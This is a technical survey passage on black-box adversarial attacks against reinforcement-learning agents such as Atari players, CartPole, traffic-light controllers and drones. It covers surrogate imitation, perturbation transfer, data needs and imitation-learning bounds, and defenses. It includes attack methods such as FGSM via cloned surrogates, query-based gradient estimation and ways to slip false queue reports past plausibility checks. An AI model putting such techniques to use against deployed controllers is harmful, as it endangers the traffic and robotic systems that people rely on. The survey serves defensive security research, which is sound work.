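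$$L=\sum_i \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_i}{\tau}\right)^{\!\top}\ln\frac{\mathrm{softmax}(q_i/\tau)}{\mathrm{softmax}(\hat q_i)}.$$

The temperature τ sets how strongly the victim's probabilities favor the top action. The loss is zero when the surrogate gives every action the same probability as the victim does. Unlike recorded actions, the values show how close the alternatives were, which should help the surrogate learn where the victim switches between actions.

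The attacker then used FGSM on the surrogate, changing each pixel by at most 13 or 26 of 255 levels. Xiao and colleagues report that perturbations from imitated surrogates did more harm in TORCS than those from independently trained agents, whether or not the surrogate had the victim's architecture. They show the difference only in graphs, without exact numbers. Both kinds of surrogate were DQNs, so the gap doesn't come from a difference in algorithm, which might explain Chen and colleagues' finding that surrogates trained with the victim's algorithm transferred best.

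In Inkawhich and colleagues' Atari tests, by contrast, the cloned policy was only as effective a surrogate as the independently trained agent, against both DQN and PPO victims. The comparison was uneven, though, because the independent agent was the same kind as the victim, while the clone was deliberately a different, smaller network. If a matching architecture helps transfer, imitation may have made up for the clone's different architecture, a benefit that the tied results would not show.

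The results could also disagree because Xiao and colleagues trained their surrogates on action values, while Inkawhich and colleagues trained theirs on actions alone. Training the same network once on action values, once on actions and once without the victim would separate these explanations. Until that is done, the TORCS result is better evidence about an attacker who can query the victim's action values than about one who can only watch it act.

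An attacker who can query those scores can instead estimate the gradient from the victim itself by changing one pixel at a time. In TORCS, this did more harm than the independently trained surrogates, but it took 14,112 queries for each 84-by-84 image. Xiao and colleagues got similar results with about 1,200 to 6,000 queries by searching mainly around pixels that had already shown a strong effect. An imitated surrogate needs queries only during training, so it is more practical when the victim has to act in real time.

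### The comparisons a convincing study needs

Comparing an attack with noise of equal size tests whether the direction of the perturbation matters. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* reports that white-box perturbations were an order of magnitude more effective than noise. Perturbations from a surrogate may be no better than noise; those of Zhao and colleagues lowered the return by about as much. The noise should change every input by the full budget ε, as FGSM does, but with the sign chosen at random. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has the same maximum, but its root-mean-square size is 42% smaller, so using it as the baseline makes the surrogate look better.

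Inkawhich and colleagues hardened their victims against noise because small uniform noise alone considerably lowered the scores of ordinary Atari agents. In Xiao and colleagues' TORCS tests, by contrast, random noise was ineffective. They compared it only with a different attack, which applies one constant perturbation to every later frame, but the victim and perturbation limits were the same, so their imitated surrogates probably beat noise too.

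Comparing the surrogate attack with *a fixed rule* shows whether the attacker needs a model. The rule should be the best one that someone who knows the task but not the victim could write, such as reporting a false lean in CartPole, a fake ball in Pong or the longest permitted queue at an intersection. It should stay within the same budget and alter the same share of observations as the surrogate attack.

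Comparing the surrogate with *an independently trained agent* shows whether the recordings help. The two should have the same architecture, training algorithm and amount of practice in the environment, so that imitation is the only difference. The comparison needs several such agents, because the choice of surrogate alone can affect the result. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that, in a common test setup for attacks on image classifiers, a lucky choice can produce high success rates and make an attack seem more transferable than it is.

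Each comparison should include both the return and the share of changed actions, since an attack can beat noise on one but not the other. The table shows which comparisons the main studies made.

| Study | Equal-size noise | Fixed rule | Independently trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Hsu | No | No | No |
| Inkawhich and colleagues | Uniform noise, with victims hardened against it | No | Yes |
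| Xiao and colleagues | Only for the constant perturbation | No | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | No | No | Only with other algorithms |
| Saleh and colleagues | Random inflation, probably smaller | Yes | No |

None of these studies included all three comparisons, and in the only one that tested a fixed rule, the rule did as much harm as the surrogate. Noise and fixed rules need no training, so adding them to an existing experiment would require little more than running the extra episodes.

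## How much data the surrogate needs

An attacker can draw on three sources of data, and published figures often cover only one of them. Recorded victim steps are the victim's observations and actions, sometimes with rewards. The attacker's own environment steps come from a copy of the task, where the surrogate trains without the victim. Shadow agents are agents that the attacker trains on the same task beforehand to learn how such agents behave. Recorded victim steps are usually the hardest to get, because the attacker can't make the victim act faster and the operator may notice the recording. The other two mostly take computing time, but they require a copy of the environment.

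### Five studies side by side

| Study | Victim and task | Attacker's access | Recorded victim steps | Own environment steps | Shadow agents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Hsu | DQN on CartPole | Observations, actions, rewards, copy of the environment | 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 | Up to 100,000 | None | Action changed at 0.7%, 15.6% or 35.0% of steps |
| Zhao and colleagues | DQN on CartPole, Space Invaders and Pong | Observations and actions | 500 episodes (100,000 steps if a CartPole episode lasts 200) | None | None | Next action predicted correctly 93%, 86% and 97% of the time |
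| *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* | Safe controllers on four simulated car and drone tasks | Observations, actions, copy of the environment with task rewards | 6,000 (20 episodes) | 12,000 | None | Safety cost per episode up from 0.1 to 257 on one task (CarRun, largest budget) |
| Saleh and colleagues | PPO on traffic lights | One road's reports, light settings | 2 episodes | None | None | 79% action agreement; average wait up from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds (lower budget) |
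| Chen and colleagues | Five algorithms on CartPole and Pong | Observations, actions, copy of the environment | 200 actions to identify the algorithm; amount for imitation not reported | Not reported | 250 per environment | Algorithm identified correctly 82% (CartPole) and 89% (Pong) of the time |

The length of a step also varies between environments. The standard CartPole simulator advances by a fiftieth of a second per step, so 5,000 steps cover 100 seconds. The traffic controller makes one decision every ten seconds, so recording 5,000 decisions would take almost 14 hours. If each of the two traffic episodes lasted an hour, the attacker recorded 720 decisions. At the other extreme, the training settings of Inkawhich and colleagues imply more than five million recorded Atari steps.

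The rows can't be meaningfully ranked by efficiency because their outcomes measure different things, and a correctly predicted action doesn't imply a successful perturbation. The attackers also had different access and perturbation budgets. The traffic attack may have needed so few recordings because lengthening a reported queue works without any surrogate. Most of the amounts are also what the researchers chose to collect. Zhao and colleagues, for example, recorded 500 episodes, but 50 might have been enough.

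Only Behzadan and Hsu, among the researchers in the table, varied the number of recordings and measured transfer each time. Doubling the recordings from 2,500 to 5,000 steps more than doubled the share of changed actions for the DQN victim but barely raised it for the A2C victim. The amount of data needed therefore seems to depend on the victim, even on the same task, though chance differences between training runs may explain part of this. The two 2026 studies in the table each used a single dataset size, and *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* leaves the effect of dataset size to future work.

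Training shadow agents can sometimes reduce the other data an attacker needs. Chen and colleagues need only 200 actions from the victim to identify its training algorithm, because they trained their classifier on 2.5 million actions by shadow agents. They discarded weak agents, so they may have trained more than 250 per environment. They also suggest starting the imitation from a shadow agent trained with the identified algorithm, which should reduce the number of environment steps.

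### Error bounds from imitation learning

Research on imitation learning asks how much worse a clone does than the expert it copies, which here is the victim. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, J a policy's expected total cost, and e the probability that the clone $\hat\pi$ and the victim $\pi^*$ choose different actions in the states the victim visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

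$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+H^2e.$$

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a clone's total error can grow with the square of the episode length, because after one wrong action the clone may keep making mistakes until the episode ends.

Suppose a CartPole clone makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 states and loses all the remaining points when it does. It then loses an average of 19 points in a 200-step episode and 107 in a 500-step one, so the loss is 5.7 times as large in an episode 2.5 times as long. The bound allows losses of up to 40 and 250 points, respectively.

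One remedy is to train the clone on the states that it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced an algorithm for this called DAgger. The clone acts in the environment, the expert labels every state the clone visits with the correct action, and the clone trains again on all the data collected so far. If e′ is the clone's error rate on its own states, then

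$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uHe'.$$

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterward. With an error rate of 0.001 and u = 2, the extra cost is at most 0.4 over 200 steps and 1 over 500 steps. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u is about as large as H, and the bound again grows with the square of H. The guarantee for DAgger itself adds a constant and assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. DAgger also needs an expert it can query, so an attacker who only has recordings can't use it.

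These two bounds start from a known error rate. To find out how many recordings it takes to reach a given rate, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, studied environments with a finite number of states, |S|. If the victim is deterministic and the clone learns from N independent episodes, then up to constant factors

$$e\lesssim\frac{|S|}{N}\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\lesssim\frac{|S|H^2}{N}.$$

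The first bound comes from counting the states missing from the recordings. A clone that memorizes a deterministic victim's actions can be wrong only in those states. If the victim is in a certain state with probability p at a given step, the probability that none of the N recorded episodes has it in that state at that step is $(1-p)^N$. The state therefore adds at most $p(1-p)^N$ to the expected error at that step. This product never exceeds about 0.37/N, so with 50 states and 500 episodes, the expected error is at most about 50 × 0.37/500, or 3.7%.

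Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the second bound in the worst case, even if the learner can query the expert in the states it visits. If the learner knows exactly how the environment responds to actions, the dependence on H falls from $H^2$ to $H^{3/2}$, or to H if the bound is allowed to improve more slowly with N. This is a theoretical reason to expect that a copy of the environment can partly replace recordings.

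Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show when the penalty for long episodes disappears. Their clone minimizes the same logarithmic loss as ordinary behavior cloning. They assume that the victim is deterministic, that its policy is among the finite set Π of policies the clone can represent, that the clone uses the same parameters at every step, and that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R. The clone's expected loss of return is then at most about

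$$\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{N}.$$

If R stays fixed, the bound doesn't depend on the length of the episode. If the agent can earn a point at every step, as in CartPole, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to H instead of its square. For example, a linear CartPole policy might have four weights and a threshold, each stored in 16 bits. There are $2^{80}$ such policies, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 55. With 500 episodes of 200 steps, the bound is 200 × 55/500 = 22 points, ignoring constant factors. The older analysis multiplies this by another 200 to give 4,400 points, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 200.

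Foster and colleagues trained clones of a simulated walking robot and of an agent playing the Atari game BeamRider, and varied the episode length. The robot clone's loss, as a share of the possible reward, didn't depend on episode length, and the Atari clone's fell slightly as episodes got longer. This is consistent with the results of Rajaraman and colleagues, whose worst cases allow the expert to follow a different rule at each time step. The victims in surrogate attacks normally use one network throughout, so the newer bound fits them better.

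### What changes when the clone is used for an attack

All the bounds on return describe a clone that acts in the environment itself. During an attack, the victim acts, and the attacker gives the surrogate each state the victim reaches. If the surrogate is wrong in 3% of these states, it mispredicts about six of every 200 actions, and these errors don't lead to further ones. The factor $H^2$ therefore has no direct counterpart in the attack. Only the theory about the error rate on the victim's own states carries over, and that rate falls as more episodes are recorded.

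The number of steps per episode matters less. Foster and colleagues point out that in the worst case, longer episodes don't lower the error rate, because the steps within an episode depend on each other. Counted in episodes, Behzadan and Hsu's largest dataset has a size of ten, not 5,000, and the traffic attack's has a size of two. Yet a traffic-light clone with data from all four roads matched 99% of the controller's decisions after two episodes. Real controllers can be much easier to copy than the worst case, so an attacker can't use these bounds to estimate how many episodes to record.

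The bounds on the error rate also apply only while the victim behaves normally. A successful attack pushes the victim into states that the recordings may not contain, where the surrogate's error rate could be anything. Zhao and colleagues give this as the reason their attacks weakened. Errors can therefore still compound, though because of the attacker's successes rather than the surrogate's mistakes. This may matter little in CartPole, because the pole can fall before the attacker needs many more good predictions. It should matter more when an attacker wants to keep an intersection congested for an hour.

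The attacker can reduce the problem by continuing to record during the attack. Each perturbation shows how the victim responds to a false observation in a disturbed state, which the original recordings lack. Retraining on these examples would resemble DAgger, with the victim supplying the labels. The replica in Behzadan and Munir's 2017 attack learned from perturbed screens as the attack went on. But the early, less reliable perturbations also reach the victim, and the operator might notice them.

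DAgger's second bound also applies to the victim itself, if one treats the victim under attack as an imperfect clone of the undisturbed victim. The error rate e′ is then the share of steps at which the attack changes the action, and u is the most that one changed action can lower the score if the victim acts normally afterward. If an attack changes 35% of the actions in a 200-step episode and u is 0.1 points, the victim loses at most 7 points. With more recordings, the attack may change more actions without doing much more damage if the additional changes come in harmless situations.

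None of these bounds covers the surrogate's gradients. Suppose a victim pushes right whenever the pole's angle is above some threshold, and the recorded angles closest to it are −0.05 (push left) and 0.05 (push right). Any threshold between them fits the data perfectly. A thousand more recordings outside that range wouldn't narrow it, but one at 0.01 would.

How accurate the gradients must be depends partly on what the attacker optimizes. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* reports tests of two attacks on a small driving robot, each run with the victim's gradients and with the surrogate's. The tests measured the average share of a 300-step drive in which the robot broke a speed or turning limit or had already left the track. For an attack that simply pushed the robot's action away from normal, this share was 83.9% with the victim's gradients but only 34.7% with the surrogate's. For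 an attack that aimed at safety violations, it fell from 81.9% to 65.2%, a drop small enough to be chance. A good objective may therefore make up for some of a surrogate's errors, though the tests with the victim's gradients had only five drives per attack.

### Coverage and volume

Consecutive observations are often nearly identical, so a large dataset can contain little information. As a rough example, suppose an attacker uses 5,000 consecutive steps to estimate how often a clone's actions match the target agent's. If the correlation between errors at neighboring steps is 0.9 and decays geometrically with the number of steps between them, the 5,000 steps give about as much information as 5,000 × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 263 independent ones. A clone would usually learn more from ten episodes with different starting positions than from one episode ten times as long.

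Near-duplicates can also make a surrogate look better than it is. If the attacker assigns single steps at random to the training and test sets, nearly every test step has a close neighbor in the training set. Zhao and colleagues shuffled their data before setting aside 10% of it, but they don't say whether they shuffled episodes or steps. Saleh and colleagues say they held out part of their two episodes, but they don't explain the split either. The dynamics model in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* had a cleaner test because the split kept episodes whole, with 16 for training and four for validation.

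Rare actions cause a different problem because the recordings may not include them. If the victim takes an action in 0.1% of situations, 1,000 independent recordings will miss it 37% of the time. A clone that never predicts the action can still reach 99.9% action agreement, even if that action is an emergency stop. Saleh and colleagues gave rare light settings more weight in the loss, which keeps the clone from ignoring them. But a setting that occurs three times in the recordings still provides only three examples, however much weight it gets.

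The safety attack gives the clearest evidence that coverage can matter more than volume. In the CarRun task, a car should stay in a corridor and below a speed limit, and only 0.04% to 0.06% of the held-out steps were violations. At that rate, 6,000 recorded transitions would contain two to four violations. For two independently trained victims, the attacker couldn't learn a working constraint score from the victim's own recordings, but could learn one from the same number of episodes of the other agent. At a budget of 0.10, the resulting attack raised the average cost from 4.9 to 102.4 for one victim and from 0 to 129.8 for the other.

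Across 11 pairs of agents on four tasks, the other agent's recordings usually worked about as well as the victim's own, with a median cost ratio of 1.03. These results measure the whole attack, including the learned constraint and dynamics, not how well the surrogate copies the victim's individual decisions.

An attacker needs more recordings to estimate the action probabilities of a victim that samples its actions. One visit to a state is enough to learn what a deterministic victim does there. If a victim pushes right 60% of the time, an estimate from 25 visits has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the attacker can't reliably tell this victim from one that pushes right half the time. After 400 visits, the standard error is about 2.4 points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so halving it takes four times as many. Rajaraman and colleagues find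 that a clone that copies the recorded frequencies can still match the victim's average return, and that the amount of data this takes doesn't grow with the number of actions. Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic dependence on episode length can return when the expert is stochastic.

On the other hand, random actions take the victim into more varied states and let the attacker see how it recovers and how strongly it prefers one action over another. This might be why, with 1,000 recordings, Behzadan and Hsu's perturbations changed the PPO2 victim's action far more often than the DQN's. If the PPO2 victim was still sampling its actions during the test, though, that could explain the difference instead.

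More recordings can't make up for inputs that the attacker can't see. The traffic attacker who watched one road saw only 4 of the 16 numbers that the controller used. Suppose a given queue on that road leads to one light setting 79% of the time and to other settings otherwise, depending on traffic elsewhere. Even with unlimited recordings of that queue, the attacker could predict the setting at most 79% of the time. Foster and colleagues' bound doesn't apply to this attacker, because it assumes that the clone can represent the victim's policy, and no function of four numbers can reproduce decisions that depend on the other twelve. Recording that road for longer would mostly improve the estimate of how often each setting follows a given queue.

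## Defenses that make copying harder or less useful

A defender can make it harder to record the victim's behavior, train a surrogate on it, or transfer perturbations from the surrogate to the victim. If these defenses fail, the defender can still check observations for perturbations before the victim acts on them. Researchers designed most defenses against copying to protect a valuable policy from theft, so they test them by measuring how well the copy performs the task. A low score for the copy is weak evidence that a defense stops the attack, because a surrogate that performs badly can still produce perturbations that transfer.

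### Noticing that someone is recording

The operator of an image classifier can look for unusual queries, such as the shifted digits that Papernot and colleagues sent to MetaMind. Chen and colleagues point out that this doesn't work against their attack, because the attacker runs the agent in its normal environment and records normal states. An attacker who only watches a deployed agent sends no queries for the operator to monitor. Other defenses for classifiers hide the confidence scores or make them less precise. That would hamper an attacker who trains on the victim's action values, as in Xiao and colleagues' driving tests, but most surrogate attacks use only the actions, which an observer can see when the agent is a robot.

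Chen and colleagues suggest detecting query patterns specific to imitation as future work. This could help against attackers who choose the victim's inputs, because the victim then repeatedly acts on false observations while the attacker trains. Chen and colleagues also suggest inventing a new training algorithm and keeping it secret, so that the attacker can't use the same algorithm to imitate the victim. The benefit may be small, since Behzadan and Hsu's perturbations transferred even without a matching algorithm.

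### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden behavior that lets an owner recognize a policy. To test whether copies inherit it, Chen and colleagues chose five states that never occur in normal CartPole and trained agents to respond to them with a fixed sequence of pushes, ending the episode after any wrong push. The owner checks a suspect agent by putting it in this artificial environment and seeing how long it lasts.

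They trained three watermarked agents with each of three algorithms (A2C, PPO and DQN) and then imitated them. In normal CartPole, the copies earned the same return as the originals. In the artificial environment, the copies' behavior and scores were quite different from the originals', so the watermark was gone. The attacker had recorded only normal states, so the recordings did not include the victim's responses to the five hidden ones. The watermark was also less reliable in the PPO and A2C originals, which sample their actions. An agent that makes each correct push with a probability of 0.99 gets through 195 pushes without a mistake only 14% of the time.

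Even a watermark that survived copying would not stop an attack. It helps an owner prove that a policy in someone else's product is stolen, but an attacker can keep the surrogate on a private computer. *FLARE* (2023), which identifies stolen policies by their response to adversarial perturbations, has the same limit because the owner needs access to the copy. The method relies on the copy making the same mistakes as the original, which is also what an attacker wants from a surrogate.

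### Randomizing the victim's actions

Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP) makes the recordings noisy. Behzadan and Hsu proposed it in 2019 without testing it. At each step, the victim picks at random among its best action $a^*$ and any action $a'$ that is nearly as good:

$$Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a')<\Omega.$$

The owner chooses the tolerance Ω. Suppose three actions have values of 10, 9.8 and 6, and Ω is 0.5. The victim then chooses between the first two and loses 0.1 on average. In the text, the loss must be below Ω, but the printed algorithm reverses the inequality. As printed, it would allow the actions worth 10 and 6, for an average loss of 2.

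The text describes Ω as a limit on the total loss, but the algorithm applies it to each action separately. An action value assumes that the victim plays normally after the current step, whereas a victim using CRoP deviates repeatedly. If every state were like the one in the example, with a discount factor of 0.99, the losses would add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, the entire value of the best action. To keep the total loss below 0.5, the victim could give up only 0.005 per step on average.

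Piazza and Behzadan corrected the inequality in their 2021 version and added a probability δ of taking the best action. Otherwise, the victim picks one of the near-best alternatives, if there are any. They limit the expected loss over N steps to N(1 − δ)ρ, where ρ is the tolerance. With δ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, that allows an expected loss of up to 30 points in 200 steps. The limit also depends on the victim's value estimates, which may be wrong.

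An attacker with more recordings can average out much of this noise. With δ = 0.7, the best action is still the most common one in every state. An attacker who picks the majority action is right at least 92% of the time after 11 visits to a state, and at least 98% after 25. A neural network needs fewer visits to each state because it also averages over similar states. Piazza and Behzadan instead estimate how many samples an attacker needs to see the best action a given number of times. Each sighting takes 1/δ samples on average, so with δ = 0.7 the attacker needs 43% more samples.

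If the victim chooses among the allowed actions with equal probability, as in the 2019 proposal, no number of recordings will show which one has the highest estimated value. But a DQN with CRoP, unlike an ordinary DQN, reveals where its values are close, because it varies its action only there. In states where the victim always takes the same action, every other action's estimated value is lower by more than the tolerance. An attacker could look for these states, so CRoP could help it decide when to perturb, though nobody appears to have tested this.

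Piazza and Behzadan tested CRoP against DQfD, the imitation method from Behzadan and Hsu's attack, on CartPole, Breakout and Space Invaders. Copies trained on randomized recordings generally had lower returns than copies trained on normal ones, but mainly early in training. This is to be expected, since a copy's later practice in the environment can correct what it learned from the recordings. Piazza and Behzadan measured only the copies' returns and did not compute any perturbations.

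The effect on the victim's performance varied by game. In one CartPole setting, the victim took an alternative action at 946 of 2,000 steps and still balanced the pole for the full 200 steps in all ten episodes. In Breakout, ten games lasted a total of 51,686 steps with mild randomization but only 8,450 when the victim deviated at nearly every step, which suggests it lost the ball much sooner.

### Policies that are useless when mixed

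Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, found a kind of randomness that more recordings don't remove. The owner trains several policies together and picks one at random for each episode. Each policy does the task reasonably well, but a clone that learns from all of them does it badly. Training maximizes

$$J=\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{ensemble}}]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{clone}}],$$

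where R is the return and β sets how much performance the owner will give up to harm the clone. Suppose one policy leaves a certain square upward and another leaves it downward, each on its own way to the goal. A clone trained on both goes up half the time and down half the time. If the neighboring squares have the same conflict, it wanders back and forth.

Zhan and colleagues tested an ensemble of two policies on a 10-by-10 grid, where the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a corner. The ensemble had an average return of −16.2, while its clone averaged −44.3, even when trained on a million recorded steps. An ordinary pair of policies with about the same return as the ensemble gave no protection, because its clone did as well as the pair. The best possible return is −9, so the ensemble took about 80% longer than necessary, although Zhan and colleagues write that it doesn't lose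 much performance.

The protection depends on the clone having no memory. A few steps of history can reveal which policy is active, and the clone can then copy that policy alone. In preliminary tests with a recurrent network, Zhan and colleagues found only a minor difference between the returns of the ensemble and its clone. Zhao and colleagues' surrogate, which takes past observations and actions as input, would probably get around the defense too. Zhan and colleagues also left out attackers who can practice in the environment, as GAIL requires. A surrogate used for perturbations never has to reach the goal itself.

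### Contaminating released recordings

Owners sometimes publish recordings of safe behavior so that others can train safe agents. They can add noise to these recordings without changing how the victim acts. Fan and colleagues tested this defense in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* against their own attack, which combines a surrogate with learned models of the dynamics and the safety rules. They contaminated the 20 recorded episodes in five ways: adding noise to the observations at two levels, adding noise to the actions, and replacing 25% or 50% of the episodes with those of a random policy. Then they retrained the attacker's models and attacked the original victim at three perturbation budgets.

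On CarCircle, where a car drives in circles between two boundaries, the safety cost under attack was between 0.71 and 1.25 times its value with clean recordings. On DroneCircle, the same task for a drone, it fell in 14 of 15 tests, to between 0.15 and 0.70 times that value. On DroneRun, where a drone flies down a corridor below a speed limit, the cost rose by a factor of 2.4 to 25 at the two smaller budgets. An episode has at most 300 steps and each can add at most one point, so the largest increase must have started from a low cost. At the smallest budget, the attack with clean recordings produced a cost of only 8.7.

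Contamination raised the prediction errors of the surrogate and the dynamics model up to 100-fold. But on CarCircle it improved the attacker's model of the safety rules. The probability that this model rated a violation as more dangerous than a safe state rose from 0.75 to between 0.82 and 0.90. Fan and colleagues don't explain why. The same noise might do more harm to an attack that relies only on a surrogate, but they didn't test one.

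The noise also makes the recordings less useful to their intended users. On DroneCircle, where contamination worked best, agents trained to imitate the contaminated recordings earned between −6 and 387, compared with 740 for agents trained on clean ones. An attacker who can watch the victim, or get clean recordings of another safe agent on the same task, doesn't need the published recordings.

### Hardening the victim

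A victim that reacts less to small changes is harder to mislead with any surrogate, because transfer depends on the size of the victim's own gradient. State-adversarial regularization trains for this directly. In its standard form, it adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_{RL}(\theta)+\beta\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big).$$

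B(s) contains every observation within the perturbation budget of s, and β sets the weight of the penalty. For each state, training searches for the false observation that changes the action probabilities most and penalizes that change. If a CartPole policy pushes right with probability 0.9 at the true observation and 0.5 at the worst false one, the divergence is 0.37. If the probability drops to 0.88 instead, the divergence is 0.002.

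Adversarial training instead trains the victim on perturbed observations. Fan and colleagues tested their attack on six kinds of hardened victims that Liu and colleagues had released, three trained under perturbations and three trained with the regularizer. Two of the regularized versions apparently use Liu and colleagues' cost-maximizing or reward-maximizing attack to choose the false observation, rather than searching for the largest divergence. The table shows the average safety cost per episode under attack with a budget of 0.10.

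| Victim | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained under reward-maximizing attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Trained under cost-maximizing attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Trained under uniform noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Regularized, largest divergence | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularized, cost-maximizing | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regularized, reward-maximizing | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

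Adversarial training protected the car well against random perturbations, lowering the cost from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but the attack still caused a cost of 65 or more. Testing only with random noise would have made these victims seem much safer than they were. On DroneRun, the adversarially trained victims did worse under attack than the ordinary one. This may be partly because the attack was unusually weak against the ordinary victim, doing less damage than random noise.

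The regularizer lowered the cost on every task where Fan and colleagues could measure it. It made the copies less useful because the victims responded less to the perturbations. Fan and colleagues retrained the attacker's models for each victim, and the surrogates predicted the regularized victims about as well as the ordinary ones, so the regularizer hadn't made copying harder. With the victim's own gradients, the attack on the best-protected car reached a cost of 7.5, so most of the protection held even against an attacker who didn't need a surrogate.

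Hardening a victim can greatly reduce its performance, even when it is not under attack. Fan and colleagues report that, without an attack, a regularized victim had a return of 553 on DroneRun, compared with 1,137 for the ordinary victim. They excluded another victim because its return was near zero. A drone that barely flies can easily stay within a speed limit, so its compliance would be weak evidence that the defense works. They tested only one trained victim for each combination of task and defense, so some of the differences in the table may come from individual training runs.

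A victim can also protect itself by staying further from danger. On CarRun, which also has a speed limit, victims trained with another safe learning algorithm drove more slowly and earned 7% to 15% less reward. The attack caused no violations at budgets up to 0.10, even when it used the victims' own gradients. At 0.20, the cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary victim. This is a much better tradeoff than the regularizer gave on DroneRun, although the algorithms may affect more than speed.

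Liu and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect both effects but says little about their relative size. If the attacker perturbs a single observation, they show that the expected discounted cost rises by at most

$$2L\varepsilon\,C_m\left(p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

L measures how quickly the victim's action probabilities change with the observation, $C_m$ is the highest cost of one step, and $p_s$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step. Making the policy half as sensitive halves the limit. With γ = 0.99, the second term in the brackets is 99, so lowering $p_s$ from 1 to 0 reduces the limit by only 1%. The limit allows for one wrong action making every later step unsafe, which is far too pessimistic for a car that can slow down again.

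### Checking the observations

The defender can also reject implausible observations. Saleh and colleagues propose this for their traffic-light controller but leave the tests to future work. The system could limit how fast a reported queue can grow and compare the reports from different roads. Such checks don't depend on how the attacker computed the false report, which matters because a fixed rule did as much harm at this intersection as the surrogate did.

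Suppose cars can join a lane at a rate of at most one every two seconds. The controller makes a decision every ten seconds, so a reported queue that grows by 20 cars between two decisions must be false. An attacker who knows about this check can add five cars at a time and reach 20 after four decisions. The check therefore delays the attack by less than a minute unless the system also notices that the extra cars never cross the intersection when their light is green. To notice this, the system would need a sensor at the stop line that the attacker can't control. Saleh and colleagues therefore want the checks tested against an attacker who adapts to them.

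Physical checks could be stricter in CartPole because the standard simulator changes the cart's position by exactly 0.02 times its velocity at each step. If an attacker with a budget of 0.01 shifts the reported position up at one step and down at the next, the change between the two reports is off by 0.02, as if the velocity were wrong by 1, which is 100 times the budget. Shifting the position by the same amount at every step would pass the check. An attacker using PGD could also limit the search to perturbations that satisfy the rule, but would have fewer to choose from. On a real machine, the check has to tolerate sensor noise, so it can miss perturbations within that tolerance.
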